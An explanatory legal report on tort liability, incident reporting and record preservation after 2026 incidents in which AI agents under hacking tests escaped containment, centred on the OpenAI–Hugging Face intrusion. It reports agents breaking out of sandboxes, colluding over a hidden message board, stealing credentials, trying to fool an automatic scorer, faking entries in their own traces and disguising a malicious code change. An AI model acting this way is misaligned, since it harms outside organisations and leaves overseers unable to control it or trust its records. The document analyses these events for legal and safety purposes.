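# Liability for Negligent Containment of AI Agents, Incident Reporting and Record Preservation

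## What containment, negligence, incident reporting and record preservation mean

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps and with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent given a task runs commands, reads the results, writes code, and opens files and websites until it finishes or somebody stops it.

During 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had left the test environment and entered other organisations' computer systems. The Indian Express listed the known cases in an August explainer. An OpenAI agent had compromised a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others; Anthropic's Claude models had breached three companies since April; and a Meta model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. These events raise the questions of who pays for the damage, what a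 developer must report, and which records it must keep.

### Agents under test

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how good it is at breaking into computers. Models on public sale are trained to refuse most requests of this kind, and often a separate filter blocks them too, so a test with both switched on mostly measures those safeguards. To find out what the model could do if a thief copied it or a user got past the filter, a developer has to switch some safeguards off and give the agent practice targets to attack. The agent being tested then has fewer restraints of its own than the version customers will use, so something outside the model has to keep it away from real companies.

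Containment means the external technical and organisational measures that keep an agent within the systems it has permission to use. The central measure is the sandbox, an isolated environment where testers can observe a system without putting the wider internet at risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends using several barriers at once, so that a fault in one does not undo the rest. In this setup, the agent's code runs in an isolated compartment of the machine and never has administrator privileges. It can call only a restricted set of operating-system functions and cannot alter the core files. A filter controls outgoing network traffic, and caps on memory and processing power stop the agent from exhausting the machine.

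Barriers like these also need human support. A person or program has to watch the agent as it runs, and someone with the authority to end the run has to be reachable whenever an alert arrives. An alert that goes unread doesn't protect anyone, although it may later become important evidence.

A containment failure occurs when an agent acts on systems it did not have permission to use. This can happen without any ingenuity by the agent. According to The Indian Express, Meta said that Irregular, which runs cybersecurity evaluations for it, had inadvertently given the model internet access through a misconfiguration. Irregular is an evaluator, an outside firm that tests a model for its developer. A mistaken setting may lead to the same damage to the company whose systems are affected as an agent defeating a well-built barrier, but the two failures suggest very different things about how careful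 the tester was.

They may also point to different companies. A law-firm note that Mondaq published in August 2026 describes how many parties can contribute to one system: one supplies the underlying model, another the agent software around it, a third the cloud servers, and others the connected platforms and the customer's own code. Working out what happened then requires establishing who controlled each part, and each party may hold only its own records.

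### Negligence

A company that wants compensation for an intrusion will probably look to tort law, the rules for remedying harm that one party wrongfully causes another. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that tort law in the United States is largely state law and that judges made most of it case by case. The rules in California may therefore differ from those in Texas. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, concludes that ordinary negligence is currently the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

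Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant ordinarily has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a certain standard of care.
- Breach: the defendant fell below that standard.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct and foreseeable enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible.
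- Damage: the claimant suffered an injury of a kind that courts compensate.

English law has much the same structure. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the duty there to the 1932 case *Donoghue*, under which a person must take reasonable care to avoid acts that could foreseeably injure "neighbours", the people those acts closely affect. The paper deals with people who use agents rather than companies that build them, and it treats foreseeability as the difficult element. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the mail program and write a message, but may not foresee that it will do something quite different on the way. A developer testing an agent's hacking ability has a weaker argument that the agent's actions were unforeseeable, and The Indian Express adds that each incident makes the next one easier to call foreseeable.

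Damage can also be an obstacle to a negligence claim. An intrusion usually causes no physical damage, but the victim has to pay for engineers' overtime and outside investigators, and may lose customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have generally been reluctant to award negligence damages for purely economic losses. They are much more willing to do so for personal injury or property damage. What counts as reasonable care in a test environment is a separate and larger dispute, and courts draw on safety statutes, industry practice and the cost of the missing precaution to decide it.

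Under a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. It can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the injury, or that someone else shares the responsibility.

### Strict liability, product liability and public nuisance

A defendant is liable for negligence only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for harm caused by an activity or product without proof of carelessness. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour who blasts dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. If the rubble hits you or the tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation even after taking every sensible precaution, because courts class a few uncommon activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil, a law professor, proposes similar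 treatment for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It is open to doubt whether courts would ever class the testing of agents as abnormally dangerous.

Product liability covers injury and property damage from defective products. In American law it is often strict, meaning that a claimant generally has to show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show carelessness. This rule is hard to apply to an escaped agent for two reasons. First, when Ramakrishnan wrote, no state court had clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Second, the rule depends on a sale, and a developer that runs an unreleased model on its own servers has not sold it. Ramakrishnan therefore counts internal use of models among the gaps in product liability that negligence can fill.

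Public nuisance differs from all of these in who sues and what for. It is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as blocking a highway or polluting a river, and a government can sue to end it. One company's repair costs fit such a claim poorly. The government would have to argue that the developer's conduct threatens something the public shares, and it would typically ask the court to order a change in that conduct. Such an order may matter more to the developer than a payment to one victim.

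Some scholars have proposed holding developers liable for torts committed by their AI agents, just as employers are liable for torts that their employees commit in the course of their work. But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, and a court would first have to decide what it means for software to commit a tort. Ramakrishnan considers these difficulties serious.

### Discovery, the preservation duty and spoliation

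In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial through a process called discovery, which a court can enforce. The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reproduces the 2026 edition of the federal rules, which allow a party to request documents and electronic data that are relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality partly by the parties' "relative access to relevant information", which should favour a victim when the developer has all the records.

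To obtain documents, the claimant describes what it wants "with reasonable particularity", and the other side has 30 days to produce it or object. If the other side refuses without good reason, the claimant can ask the judge for an order. A party that disobeys the order risks having the judge treat the disputed facts as proved against it, or losing the case outright. Claimants can also obtain documents from companies outside the lawsuit, which could include an evaluator.

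Some limits on discovery would matter here. A developer can ask the judge to restrict who sees its trade secrets. It might also withhold its lawyers' account of an incident, because material that a party or its lawyers prepared in anticipation of litigation is ordinarily exempt from discovery. A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results, and a developer whose testing software writes one during every run could hardly claim that it was preparing for a lawsuit. Timing is probably the most important limit, because discovery normally opens only after somebody has sued and the two sides have conferred about the case, unless a court orders otherwise.

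Months can pass between an intrusion and that point, and computer records seldom last unless someone decides to keep them. The preservation duty is meant to cover this interval by requiring a party to keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit or investigation. In the federal courts, the duty comes from judge-made law. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) makes clear that the written rule on lost electronic data did not create it. States have their own versions. Colorado's Supreme Court, as summarised in Clark Hill's *Colorado Supreme Court Clarifies When the Duty to Preserve Evidence Begins*, requires litigation to be "imminent, likely, or reasonably anticipated" before the duty applies, so a distant possibility is not enough.

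Spoliation is the failure to meet this duty. Coastal Carolina University's *Spoliation* uses the definition from the 1999 case *West v. Goodyear*, which covers destroying evidence, altering it or failing to preserve it. In federal court, the penalties for losing electronic records depend heavily on intent. Suppose a developer should have kept its traces but took no reasonable steps to do so, and the traces can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order only what is needed to cure that harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the traces were unfavourable, or enter judgment against the developer, only after finding that the developer meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Deleting traces on a routine schedule, before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit, breaches no preservation duty.

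### Reports, notices and disclosures

In regulation, an incident report is a notice of a failure or near miss sent to a public authority, whether or not the authority publishes it. A notice to the victim goes to the organisation whose systems the agent entered. A public disclosure is open to everyone, usually as a post on the developer's own website. When a newspaper writes that a company "reported" an incident, it may mean any of these.

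A developer can notify the victim, report to a state agency or disclose an incident publicly without doing the other two. A victim who is notified promptly can fix the vulnerability, save its own logs before they expire and talk to a lawyer. A confidential report to an agency does not help the victim do any of this, but the agency can compare reports from several developers and ask follow-up questions. That is difficult with a blog post, where the company has chosen the facts and the wording. Public disclosure reaches people the developer would not have thought to tell, such as other developers with the same weakness in their test environments.

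A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an agent might reach an outside network but do nothing further, leaving no victim to notify and little pressure on the developer to publish anything. Unless a law requires the developer to report the failure to an authority, no one else may ever find out. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to report incidents, but how far those laws apply to tests of unreleased models depends on their definitions.

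### Who holds the evidence

A software company that finds unfamiliar activity in its systems may have logs showing which accounts the intruder used, which files it opened and when. The logs may well not identify the organisation behind the intrusion, or even show that an AI agent carried it out. The company does not know whom to sue until it learns this from its own investigation or from the developer.

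To prove breach, an injured party needs to know what containment was in place on the day, whether an alert went off, who was on duty, how long the run continued afterwards, and whether earlier runs had shown the same behaviour. The developer or its evaluator holds nearly all of this information. The problem is an old one in tort law. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, a 1944 California case, Justice Traynor observed that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as the manufacturer does, and his reasoning helped to justify strict liability for defective products.

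Ramakrishnan calls the modern version the proof-of-breach problem, and he does not think it is fatal to claims. Where a model has behaved egregiously, he expects discovery to produce enough evidence of carelessness for the claim to reach a jury. But getting that far is expensive and uncertain, which lowers the value of any settlement and may deter people from suing. He therefore proposes letting juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, without further proof. His main examples, however, are chatbots that allegedly encouraged a suicide or reinforced a delusion, where the family knows which company made the product. The victim of an intrusion may not know which company made the agent, and it needs evidence of what the agent did before it can show a malfunction. His argument also assumes that somebody sues, since discovery requires a lawsuit. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement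 Delangue, has said that he has no plans to sue.

Liability by itself may make the shortage of evidence worse. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame through AI systems, points out that a system's internal risk assessments can supply the estimates of probability and loss that a court needs to weigh a precaution against a danger. Because these assessments can help claimants, a legal department worried about lawsuits has a reason to prefer that nobody write them down. Ramakrishnan likewise expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He concludes that tort law is not enough without regulation in advance, under which public bodies or neutral experts check the developers' work.

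Missing records also hurt a careful developer, which cannot show without them that its barriers were sound or that its staff stopped the run within minutes. Even when nobody is seeking compensation, a public investigator needs the same records as a victim's lawyer would to find out why the containment failed, and needs them before the developer's storage system overwrites them.

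## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and how it was reconstructed

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test.

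According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August, agents left the test environment and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those later took part in the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. The difficulty of the test seems to have contributed. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some are probably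 impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among these 198.

Hugging Face first described the damage on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and digital keys that the company's services use. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It published a fuller reconstruction at the end of July, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

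OpenAI lists more damage. Its agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace the credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Its disclosure doesn't include the cost.

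### Three alerts before OpenAI understood

OpenAI had warnings well before the intrusion. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

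A week later, on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the same service and it went down. An alert the next day led responders to discover that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

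OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that time, or understand what the communication between agents meant. Its on-call responders had identified the board on 27 June, and a claimant would probably argue that the company knew what they knew. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that estimate. If the estimate is right, it would help a claimant show that a workable precaution was missing.

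Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It made the incident public on 16 July. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but still didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

The third alert, on 19 July, concerned OpenAI's own systems. Agents in a later test had broken out again and were gaining control of parts of the company's research infrastructure. The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. They saw no connection with Hugging Face at first, but this attack led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done there.

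The connection between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside hosting service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

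OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, nine or ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the same day that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Negligence doesn't require malice, so his view of OpenAI's motives would not settle a negligence claim.

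### What each company could see

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruding agents' actions, dating from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Most of the reconstruction depended on a sandbox that a customer of another cloud provider was running. The agents had taken it over and directed the attack from there. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox, and it then matched them against its own platform logs. Victims can't count on recovering such logs. If the agents had wiped the sandbox, Hugging Face would have had only its platform logs to work from.

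Reading the logs was difficult too, because the agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then succeeded with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Using this model also kept the stolen credentials within the company. A smaller company might not have been able to analyse the same logs as fully.

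Hugging Face could work out from these records how the intruder got in, which commands it ran, which credentials it had exposed and which customer datasets it had opened. It could also confirm that its public models had not been altered, which no outsider could have confirmed for it. But it could not tell who was responsible. In its disclosure, it wondered whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model that never had any. The later reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, refers throughout to "the agent", and only OpenAI's records could show that there were hundreds of agents.

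OpenAI held the traces, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, as well as the task instructions, the contents of the message board, and the history of its own alerts and how staff had responded to them. It could use these records to identify the models, follow the behaviour back to May, and describe what the agents were trying to do. But nobody had looked at the evidence in its systems that its agents were responsible, and on 17 July it was asking Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe.

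Identifying the source of the attack took evidence from both companies. OpenAI had credentials stolen from Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had a server name that belonged to OpenAI, but neither clue meant much on its own. OpenAI helped by calling Hugging Face; if it had quietly deleted the files instead, Hugging Face might have had to rely on the server name to identify its attacker.

Investigators can also check the two sets of records against each other. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off access on 13 July, and the traces that Wijk and colleagues read are consistent with that. Investigators could check the extent of the damage in the same way, by comparing what the agents recorded receiving with what Hugging Face's systems recorded sending. METR and Redwood did not attempt this because it was outside their remit.

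The published accounts still disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its August report. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

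Looking up the answers is an ordinary form of cheating that a tester should expect. Hundreds of agents cooperating to deceive a scorer is stranger, and OpenAI might argue in court that this made the harm hard to foresee. The argument would be weaker for the message board, since OpenAI's staff had seen one in May.

The public accounts also changed as evidence came in. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that an edit replaced a stronger statement about answer keys with one about apparent connections to the test, and that OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach accepts corrections if they are dated, because readers can then tell what each company knew and when. A court may find the early versions as useful as the final one.

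### What METR and Redwood Research were given

OpenAI quickly invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who began work at its offices on 29 July. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI proposed the last question and set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

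OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 traces that included the models' reasoning. Many of the traces were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data. They also couldn't run the research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

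OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text saying so, and they wrote that it had not.

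Wijk and colleagues report gaps in their data. To test whether it was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the traces of the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, though many traces lacked a small part of what the agent had done. They were also missing some of the communication that took place elsewhere. The traces did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

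The agents also tampered with the traces, which is a more worrying problem for anyone who wants to use them as evidence. At least 96 traces, about 7%, contain faked entries that show a different command from the one that ran. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler tampering, since successful tampering might leave no sign. The message board could also have been altered. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough control of the system that stored it to make deletions feasible. The investigators thought it unlikely that any agent had materially altered the copy.

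OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues report altered outputs in the traces that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log. An investigator would then need to know which log is reliable and ask for it by name.

Three people could not get through 1,300 traces of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose trace they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysing agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive.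 The investigators found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed one.

### How independent the investigation was

The METR and Redwood report deserves a good deal of trust on the agents' behaviour. The investigators published an explanation of the attack that differs from OpenAI's and reported tampering that OpenAI plays down. They also pushed for better data and got it. On their first two visits, they had about 285 traces, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 traces, including some they already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They revised their report substantially as a result.

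That improvement depended on OpenAI's cooperation, which the investigators had no way to compel. If the company had refused, their findings would have rested on the narrower selection. They could check one OpenAI dataset against another, but they had few ways to check either against records that OpenAI did not control.

METR also had its own reasons to be careful, because it depends on good relations with AI companies and wants them to keep sharing information about incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right to the records would not have to weigh what to publish against the risk of losing access.

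The bigger limitation of the METR and Redwood report is its scope. The agreed terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. They also excluded the earlier episodes in May and the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Someone deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care would want to know about almost all of these things, so the METR and Redwood report offers little on that question even if it is entirely correct.

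OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but describes it as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". OpenAI could therefore try to withhold CrowdStrike's analysis in a lawsuit, though it would have little basis for withholding the underlying traces and alert logs.

According to The Decoder, METR itself has called for a full independent investigation that would also examine whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could make basic facts public sooner.

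OpenAI's account still lacks some basic facts. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. The METR and Redwood report partly fills this gap by confirming that the instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness. Neither report explains why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

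## Negligence claims by companies whose systems an agent entered

Hugging Face could bring a negligence claim against OpenAI, although its chief executive, Delangue, has no plans to. He told CBS in an interview broadcast in August that he feared a spread of cyberattacks by AI agents whose creators are not accountable for them, The Indian Express reports. Having no plans to sue doesn't waive the claim, and American limitation periods for negligence are commonly two or three years. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, notes that the usual practical obstacles to a suit are missing because OpenAI has identified itself, has published its decision to weaken the models' safeguards, and can afford to pay. He still expects Hugging Face to struggle because it would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless.

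### Duty to strangers on the internet

A judge first decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Without one, the claim fails early even if the claimant could prove everything else, as Bambauer explains in *Negligent AI Speech* (2023). Her essay is about chatbots that give harmful advice, but the same requirement applies to intrusion claims.

The general American rule would give little support to a developer that argued it can't owe care to every computer on the internet. People who create a risk of physical harm by their own conduct owe reasonable care to those they endanger, including strangers, as a driver does to a pedestrian he has never met. Courts are far more reluctant to make someone protect a stranger from a danger that somebody else created. A developer that gives an agent hacking tools and tells it to attack something has itself created the danger, so its position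 is much closer to the driver's.

The duty has limits. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards pushed a passenger onto a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales at the far end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court held that the guards had not been negligent towards her, because nothing about the package suggested danger to somebody standing so far away. Hugging Face has a stronger claim than Palsgraf had, because it hosts AI datasets, including some connected with the test, and OpenAI could have expected an agent trying to cheat to look there.

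English judges considered a comparable escape in *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht Co.* (1970). Boys from a youth detention centre escaped from an island at night while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the supervisors could owe a duty to the owners of boats moored nearby, because the boys would obviously need a boat to get away. American courts don't have to follow that decision, and the comparison is awkward for claimants because only a few yachts were near the island, while an agent on the internet can reach almost any exposed machine. A judge who worries about unlimited liability may accept the duty but restrict the kinds of loss it covers.

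### Breach and the Hand formula

To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, judges and lawyers often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk, and the employee who should have been aboard to look after it was ashore. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

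where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss if the harm happens.

In a hypothetical case, a developer could pay $2 million a year to have engineers check every network barrier and watch its agents around the clock, and an escape would cost outsiders $50 million. Before any developer has seen an agent escape, a careful one might put the yearly probability at 1%. The expected loss is then 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer can reasonably do without it. After several escapes, a careful developer would raise its estimate to 20%. The expected loss is now $10 million, five times the cost of the precaution, and a developer that still does without it is negligent.

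The two sides of the formula are equal at a probability of 4%, so a claimant with these figures only needs to show that the risk was clearly above 4%, not that it was as high as 20%. The example also assumes that the precaution works perfectly. If it would only cut the probability from 20% to 8%, it reduces the expected loss by 12% of $50 million, or $6 million, and is still worth buying. If it would only cut the probability to 17%, it reduces the expected loss by $1.5 million, which is less than its $2 million cost.

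In practice nobody can measure P this precisely, and juries rarely hear the formula. The judge usually tells them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's position. The formula is most useful for showing which facts the two sides will dispute.

The strength of a negligence claim depends largely on which missing precaution the claimant picks. Weil thinks Hugging Face's strongest argument is that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing the models' safeguards, but he doubts it would succeed, given what OpenAI knew at the time and how useful such tests are. In Hand's terms, B would include everything OpenAI could no longer learn about its models. But Weil wrote in July, before OpenAI published its account of the earlier warnings. A claimant can now challenge the decisions to let the run continue on 27 June and to restart the evaluations on 7 July, rather than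 the design of the test. Pausing for a week or two to investigate would have been a much smaller burden than giving up the tests.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't prove that a company was negligent by pointing to safety measures it adopted after an accident, because otherwise companies might put off repairs for fear of a lawsuit. A court could still admit evidence of the monitoring that OpenAI has since installed for other purposes, for instance if OpenAI claimed that such monitoring was not feasible in July. Several federal appeals courts have declined to extend the rule to a company's investigation of what went wrong, so much of OpenAI's August report might be admissible.

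OpenAI could also reply that other developers were no more careful. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the weather reports that would have sent it to shelter, and tug owners did not generally supply one. Hand still held the tugs' owners liable. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and available device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

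Industry custom still counts as evidence, and it may soon help claimants more than developers. If most developers start checking their test networks before every run, a developer that doesn't will find it hard to justify skipping the check.

### How each disclosure makes the next escape more foreseeable

The P in Hand's formula is the probability of harm that a careful developer would have estimated beforehand, so it matters a great deal when incidents became public. OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler then advised clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". OpenAI reported a further incident on 4 August, Meta's breach became public around the same time, and Google confirmed three more in September.

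The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had sent phishing emails to real developers and planted malicious code in a real software project, according to The Record. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access for the test. After reports like this, a developer that sets up a similar test in late 2026 without checking what its agents can reach will find it very hard to argue that a breach was unforeseeable.

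Incidents announced later do not count against a developer for tests it had already run. Claude first broke into an outside organisation in April and Google's Gemini did so in May, before anyone had announced a comparable incident. A court should judge those tests by what the companies knew or should have known that spring. This argument is weaker for OpenAI, because its staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. A private warning raises the probability of harm that a developer should have foreseen as much as a public one would.

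The number of announcements may also overstate the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the test breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came from the same issue at the evaluator Irregular. She argues that the breaches reflect poor supplier management rather than what the models can do, because they came from one badly configured test environment and not from four developers separately losing control of their models. The Hugging Face intrusion had a separate cause. A developer that never used Irregular could therefore say that it had heard of two kinds of failure, neither of which resembled its own set-up.

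Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) allows a rough estimate of P. It describes a search through 141,006 test runs, which found six that had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Developers start runs by the thousand, so the relevant probability is the one for the whole programme of tests, although a developer's lawyer would call the risk tiny. If every run carried that average risk independently, 10,000 runs would have roughly a one-in-three chance of producing at least one breach. That assumption is crude, because four of the six runs used the same scenario. The danger was concentrated in a few faulty set-ups, and a properly sealed test would carry much less risk.

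A developer may say that it expected some trouble but nothing like what happened, as OpenAI might about its agents' joint effort to fool a scorer. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it came about was strange. Unauthorised access to someone else's computers is the kind of harm that containment exists to prevent. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, argues similarly in a paper summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* that being unable to predict every output does not excuse a developer from responsibility for known kinds of failure. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that a jury may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards.

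### Causation

Causation is fairly simple for a claim about OpenAI's restart of its evaluations on 7 July, because without it none of these agents would have been running to break into Hugging Face on 11 July. A claim about missing monitoring must also show that somebody would have acted on an alert in time. If OpenAI is right that its new monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, even responders as slow as those of 19 July would have had time to act.

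The defendant might argue that it isn't liable because something else intervened between its carelessness and the harm. A deliberate crime by another person is sometimes enough, but an agent is not a person in law, and a defendant in California can't use the system's autonomy as a defense. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it pointed to people or companies, such as the customer whose sandbox at another cloud provider the agents took over. If that customer had been careless, a court would be more likely to divide the blame than to release OpenAI from liability.

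### Purely financial loss

Hugging Face's biggest legal problem may be the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, meaning losses that do not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. If a careless lorry driver damages a bridge, its owner can claim for the repairs, but shops that lose customers during the repairs usually get nothing. Judges adopted the rule because financial harm spreads so widely that one careless act could otherwise lead to almost unlimited claims.

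California's Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Gas escaping from an underground storage field had driven thousands of households out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood for months, and local businesses sued for lost income. The court did not let them recover those losses, although they were easy to foresee. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all headquartered in California, so the same law may well govern a victim's claim.

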